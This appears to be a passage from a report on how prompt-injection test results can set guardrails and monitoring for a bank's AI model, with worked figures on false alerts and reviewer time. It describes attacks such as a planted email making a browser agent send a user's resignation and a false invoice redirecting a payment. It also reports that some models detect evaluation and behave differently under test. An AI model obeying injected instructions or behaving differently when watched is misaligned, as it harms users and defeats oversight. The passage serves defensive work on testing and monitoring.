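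In its own tests in nine languages, Cisco wrongly flagged between 2.3% and 5.8% of harmless conversations. This rate counts only harmless conversations, so it does not depend on the number of attacks. Cisco argues that it would be much lower in live use because attacks are rarer there, but it would fall only if real customers' messages were easier to classify. If a bank received 10,000 harmless messages and ten attacks a day, the guardrail would catch about eight attacks and raise 890 false alarms at the rates Sendín measured. Cisco also reports that 90% of checks finish within 40 milliseconds and 99% within 250, so a bank would know what delay to expect.

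Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* explains how test results can change a guardrail. In the company's paid product, a language model turns successful attacks into written rules. The guardrail then scores live messages against the rules, and staff set the scores at which it warns or blocks. After a new test, staff have to tell the product to regenerate the rules. This keeps any rules they wrote by hand, but it may restore an automatic rule they deleted for causing false alarms.

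The main limitation for the bank's assistant is that the product does not generate rules for tool calls, so staff would have to write the rule that checks a payment before it goes out. Promptfoo also acknowledges that the guardrail blocks attacks similar to those already found, and that entirely new types require more testing. It publishes no measurements of how well the generated rules work.

Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes a product that leaves even more work to the customer. Its test reports recommend guardrail settings for each type of weakness, and the customer's staff then create and apply them.

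OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searched for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the changes.

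Linking tests to guardrails can also make a company pay less attention to a weakness. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing security work, offers an AI tool that looks for Cisco guardrails that might already cover a test finding. An AI agent can then help staff defer the finding and create rules that automatically defer similar ones. This saves time if the guardrail works, but a guardrail designed for a type of attack may miss the particular attack the testers found. The bank should therefore repeat that attack, and some variations of it, with the guardrail on before it defers the repair.

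## How a test result can set the level of monitoring

After a bad test result, a bank can block the release, fix the weakness and test again, put off the repair because a guardrail covers the weakness, or keep the system running and monitor it more closely. The regulators, companies and researchers described so far document closer monitoring much less thoroughly than the other three responses.

### What happens after a bad score

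| Response | Documented examples | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Block the release | Red Hat's software can stop a change if its score misses a threshold. The EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems set limits before they test | Weaknesses in the version already in use |
| Fix and retest | Microsoft retrained Phi-3 between rounds of attacks. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
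| Add or adjust a guardrail | Promptfoo turns successful attacks into rules. Cisco generates guardrails for the weaknesses it finds. Palo Alto Networks recommends settings | Attacks that get past the guardrail |
| Monitor more closely | The test of Jingjai, the Thai benefits assistant, ended with a recommendation for tighter monitoring | The weakness itself |

Jingjai is the only one of these cases in which an attack test led to a call for closer monitoring.

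Several other approaches come close to setting the level of monitoring from a test result. Microsoft's platform can alert staff to a bad scan but leaves any change in monitoring to them. Zhu and Yang use attacks from their tests to change what TrajGuard looks for, but they don't change the score at which it blocks. The Federal Reserve suggests closer monitoring for unvalidated models, and some Singaporean banks monitored their pilots more closely, but both were responding to uncertainty rather than to a measured weakness.

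Companies may do more than they publish. A bank that announced closer monitoring of its invoice reader would be telling attackers where to look.

Blocking a release leaves the old version running, possibly with the same weakness. A repair removes the cause, but a bank that rents its model may have to wait for the supplier to make it. A guardrail is quicker to install but can turn away honest customers. Monitoring stops an attack only if someone acts on the alert in time, so it makes most sense for the risk that remains after the bank has fixed and filtered what it can.

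### A precedent in ordinary computer security

Security staff already adjust monitoring to known weaknesses in ordinary software. NIST's *SP 800-137*, a 2011 guide for US government agencies, explains how often to check controls, meaning safeguards such as a firewall or a procedure for closing the accounts of staff who leave. If assessors find a weakness in a control, staff monitor that control more often until they repair it, and they give serious weaknesses more attention than minor ones.

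Under the guide, an agency may also increase its monitoring, temporarily or permanently, if someone develops an attack on a technology it uses. It may use risk scores to justify increasing or reducing monitoring. An incident or a major change can also prompt an unscheduled assessment.

In Open Security Architecture's copy of NIST's catalogue of security controls, the entry on system monitoring tells organisations to adjust the level of monitoring when risk changes.

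By inference, a bank could apply the same principle by treating a high attack success rate as a known weakness. The 2011 guide, however, is largely about how often staff check a control or a security measure. A monitor on an AI assistant may already examine every session, so closer monitoring would mean more sensitive alerts, fuller records and faster human review.

NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI. Its draft outline for predictive systems, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), published in January, proposes controls for penetration testing, continuous monitoring and system monitoring as separate entries. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no later draft in October. The planned volumes on generative AI and agents could connect the entries, but NIST doesn't expect to finish the series until 2027.

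### An illustrative trigger rule

The following rule is an illustration created for this report. None of the organisations above has published or tested it, and all its limits are assumptions. The bank applies the rule separately to each path an attacker could use to reach the assistant, such as typed messages or uploaded invoices, and counts the warning signs.

| Input | Warning sign |
|---|---|
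| Risk tier | The bank has put this use in its highest tier |
| Attack success rate | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is above 5% |
| What the system can do | An attack on this path could cause an action that staff can't reverse |
| Test age | The next adaptive test is overdue, or someone has changed the model, prompt, tools or guardrails since the last one |

The number of signs determines the level of monitoring.

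| What changes | Default (no signs or one) | Raised (two signs) | High (three or four signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Every tool call | Every tool call, with the documents the assistant read | The full session |
| Alert threshold | Standard | Standard | Lower, so that the monitor flags more sessions |
| Human review of alerts | Within three days | Within one day | Within an hour, with any payment on hold until then |
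| Next adaptive test | In six months | In three months | In one month |

The rule uses the upper end of the interval so that a small test can't make a system look safe. The bank can lower the upper end by running more attacks, which gives it a reason to test properly.

An assistant that gives out opening hours would usually stay at the default level even if most attacks on it worked, because they could do little harm. An assistant that is in the highest tier and can make irreversible payments already has two signs before testing, so its monitoring can never fall below the raised level, however good its test results are.

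If the upper end is above 20% and the action is irreversible, the bank turns the action off rather than relying on monitoring. In the invented invoice test from the discussion of adaptive attacks, nine of 60 requests succeeded and the upper end was 26%, so the bank would stop the assistant from paying invoices.

Suppose engineers then repair it, and two of 100 new attacks succeed. The interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. The bank can turn payments back on, but the invoice path now has three warning signs and gets the high level of monitoring.

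To step back down, the bank must rerun each attack that worked before several times, and every run must fail. It also needs a new adaptive test with an upper end below 3%, which takes at least 125 independent attacks with no successes, or about 185 with one. The 3% limit is lower than the 5% limit for stepping up so that small random changes don't keep switching the level. If staff confirm a successful attack in live use, the path returns to the high level at once.

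A team could also pass by luck if it retested often enough. If the attacks' true success rate is 3%, there is about a 2% chance that all 125 attacks in a test fail. But over 12 monthly tests, the chance of at least one such result is about 24%. The bank should therefore combine the results of all tests since the last repair.

The rule treats an upper end of 6% the same as one of 19%, and its retest dates have no experimental basis. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises workshops that NIST's AI centre held with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists how often to monitor, and how to balance automated and human checks, among the open questions.

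The rule also leaves out some of what determines risk. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that companies should not set priorities by attack success rate alone. They express risk as:

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

E is exposure (how many users, documents and tools can reach the system), F is how feasible an attack is, I is its impact, D is the maturity of the defences, and O is observability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what happened. The function f is unspecified, so a bank can't calculate R from the formula, but it can use the five factors as a checklist.

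Of the items on that list, the illustrative rule covers impact well and feasibility partly. It includes defences only to the extent that they lower the success rate, and it leaves out exposure. It also depends on good observability. If a supplier's service doesn't record which documents the assistant read, the bank can't increase that logging and may have to restrict the assistant instead.

### What a lower alert threshold costs

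Suppose the bank's assistant handles one million sessions a month, of which 200 are attacks. All the figures in this example are assumptions. At the standard threshold, the monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions. It raises 180 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so about 3.5% of its alerts are true.

With a lower threshold, the monitor catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions. If the bank used this threshold everywhere, it would catch ten more attacks and get about 15,000 more false alerts.

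Now suppose tests show that the assistant's weakness is in how it reads invoices. The sessions where it does this number 50,000 a month and include 160 of the 200 attacks. If the bank lowers the threshold only for those sessions, it catches eight more attacks and gets about 750 more false alerts.

| Alert threshold | Attacks caught | False alerts | Extra false alerts for each extra attack caught |
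|---|---|---|---|
| Standard everywhere | 180 | About 5,000 | – |
| Lower everywhere | 190 | About 20,000 | About 1,500 |
| Lower for invoices only | 188 | About 5,750 | About 93 |

The targeted change brings most of the benefit with a twentieth of the false alerts because attacks are much more common on the invoice path, where they make up 0.32% of sessions, compared with about 0.004% elsewhere.

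However, the figure of 160 has to come from live use, not from an attack test. At the standard threshold, staff would see it in their confirmed alerts, because about 144 of the 180 would involve invoices.

If the 200 attacks were spread evenly over all sessions, only ten would be on the invoice path. A lower threshold there would catch one more attack every two months and produce about 1,500 false alerts for each additional attack caught, the same ratio as elsewhere. The test result could still justify the change. If attacks succeed 4% of the time on the invoice path and 0.2% elsewhere, each attack caught there is 20 times as likely to be one that would have succeeded.

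The example also assumes that the monitor catches dangerous attacks as readily as clumsy ones. To check this, the bank can replay its successful test attacks with the monitor on and count the alerts.

### The case for monitoring whatever the tests show

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that every application built on a language model needs comprehensive monitoring. They call red teaming "episodic and anticipatory" because testers work at particular times and try the attacks they have thought of. New attacks, and attacks that depend on how one company has set up its system, may appear only once the system is in use.

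Their approach is modeled on endpoint detection and response, in which security staff continuously watch a company's computers for signs of a break-in and have procedures ready for handling one. They want companies to treat attacks on AI the same way, as a normal part of operating the system.

They divide an application's work into eight stages, from the user's request to the final answer, and list signals to record for 14 kinds of threat. Several of these signals would suit the bank's assistant: a tool that should return data returns something worded as an instruction, a payment is far larger than usual, a user sends many near-copies of a request that the assistant has refused, or the same document keeps turning up in sessions that break the rules.

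Zhang and colleagues also explain why guardrails can't replace this monitoring. A guardrail usually checks one input, output or sequence of actions. A false invoice might look harmless when the assistant reads it, and the resulting payment might look ordinary by itself. A monitor that connects the two could detect that the account number came from the invoice and differs from the supplier's usual one.

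This is a good argument for monitoring every system to some extent, but it doesn't show how closely to monitor each one. The paper argues for a position and does not measure how many attacks such monitoring would catch or how many false alerts it would raise. Its proposals also need people to investigate what the monitors find, and their time is limited.

Suppose staff take five minutes to check an alert. In the example above, the standard threshold requires about 430 hours of work a month, or about three full-time reviewers. The lower threshold everywhere requires about 1,680 hours, or 11 reviewers. The targeted change requires about 495 hours.

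If the bank had only 450 hours to check alerts, a more sensitive monitor could make the bank less secure. Staff could check about 5,400 of the roughly 20,000 alerts. If they picked them at random, they would find about 51 attacks, compared with 180 at the standard threshold. They could avoid most of this shortfall by checking the alerts with the highest risk scores first, but then they would mostly be checking the same sessions as at the standard threshold.

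Zhang and colleagues note that legitimate instructions can be hard to tell apart from malicious ones, so stricter detection inconveniences honest users. They want staff to rank alerts by severity. To limit delays, they also propose running simple, fixed checks on everything and using a language model only for ambiguous or high-risk cases.

The bank could use attack tests to help decide which cases count as high-risk, though the paper does not propose this. It would log activity and run lightweight checks on every path, since it can't investigate an unexpected attack without records. It would then assign reviewers where tests have found weaknesses or where live alerts show that attackers are active. Test results would only add to this minimum level of monitoring.

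### Weak tests and tests that teams learn to pass

A low attack success rate may mean only that the test was weak, as with the fixed attack that never worked on GPT-5 Mini.

A model can do better in a test than in live use for two further reasons. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, so they may behave differently in tests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a model may have memorised a public set of test questions, in which case its results would overstate its security.

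A bad result should count for more than a good one, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attempt didn't work. NIST allows organisations to use risk scores to reduce monitoring as well as increase it, but a bank shouldn't stop monitoring an AI system because of a low attack success rate.

A rule that ties monitoring to a score also gives teams a reason to improve the score without making the system safer, because closer monitoring costs money and delays customers. With the lower threshold on the invoice path, the monitor would flag about 1,000 harmless sessions a month, and some customers would have to wait for a payment.

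The easiest way to lower the overall success rate is to add attacks that never work. Ineffective techniques have the same effect in Microsoft's scans. The bank should therefore apply the monitoring rule to the success rate of the type of attack that succeeds most often.

A team may also train the assistant, or adjust its filters, to stop the particular attacks in the test. This is useful if it also stops similar attacks, but the score alone can't show that. Validators can keep some attacks secret from the team and compare how often each set succeeds after each repair. If one of 150 familiar attacks succeeds and 12 of 150 secret ones do, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. If the two sets were about equally hard to stop before the repair, it probably worked mainly on the attacks the team already knew.

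Severity ratings such as Dreadnode's can also mislead, so a bank that uses them to trigger monitoring should first adjust them for what its application can do.

### Monitoring in place of a repair

Closer monitoring can become an excuse not to fix a weakness, because it is often easier to arrange than a repair and a manager can point to it as evidence that the bank has responded. In NIST's guide, staff record weaknesses in a plan with milestones for fixing them, and the extra monitoring of a weak control lasts until the repair is complete. A bank could give every repair a deadline and, if the team misses it, turn off the affected action unless a senior executive accepts the risk in writing.

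The invoice example shows why the repair still matters. With 160 attacks a month and a 4% success rate, about six would succeed if nobody intervened. A monitor that catches 95% of these, and holds each payment until staff have checked it, would let through about one every three months. If it caught only half, about three a month would get through. A repair that reduced the success rate to 0.4% would keep the number below one a month even if the monitor missed every attack.

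Sometimes the bank can't fix a weakness, perhaps because it is in a vendor's model or because every known fix would stop the assistant from doing its job. The bank can then reduce the possible harm, for example by allowing invoice payments only to accounts that the supplier has used before. If it relies on monitoring instead, it should record who accepted the remaining risk and when they will review that decision.

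### Turning incidents into new tests

When an attack succeeds in live use, the bank learns of a weakness that its tests missed or its repairs didn't cover. Rao and colleagues want monitoring findings to inform system design and pre-release tests. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make updating the test set part of incident response, along with steps such as isolating a malicious document and returning to an earlier version of the model.

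*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes how to turn attacks that testers find into regular tests. In an exploration stage, people or automated attackers search for failures. Staff then sort the successful attacks and turn some into repeatable tests, which they add to the regular test sets in a consolidation stage. A company can also use the records in its risk register, the list of risks it is managing. The same method would work for attacks by real criminals.

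Suppose a false invoice gets a payment past all the bank's defences. Staff first need to recreate the conditions, which they can do only if the logs contain the model version, the documents the model read, the details of each tool call and any human approvals. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend recording all of these. Staff should replace the customer's personal details with invented ones before storing the attack as a test.

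They then run the attack several times on a copy of the version that failed. If the attack never works, the test is missing something, and passing it after the repair would not show that the repair worked. Once the test reproduces the failure, engineers repair the assistant and validators run the test again. The validators also write variations of the attack in different words, languages and file formats, and keep some secret from the engineers.

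If the monitor also missed the attack, the bank has two failures to fix and needs a test for each. The first test checks whether the assistant still follows the instructions in the invoice. The second feeds the recorded session to the monitor and checks that it raises an alert, so the bank will notice if a later change makes the monitor miss the attack again.

The bank doesn't need a new test for every attack it detects. If 150 of the month's 180 confirmed attacks use the same template, one test and a few variations are enough to cover those 150. The number of attacks still matters for setting the alert threshold and deciding which repair to make first.

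Tests based only on alerts would increasingly resemble the attacks the monitor can already detect. The bank should also check customers' complaints, disputed payments and unexplained losses, which can reveal attacks that never set off an alert.
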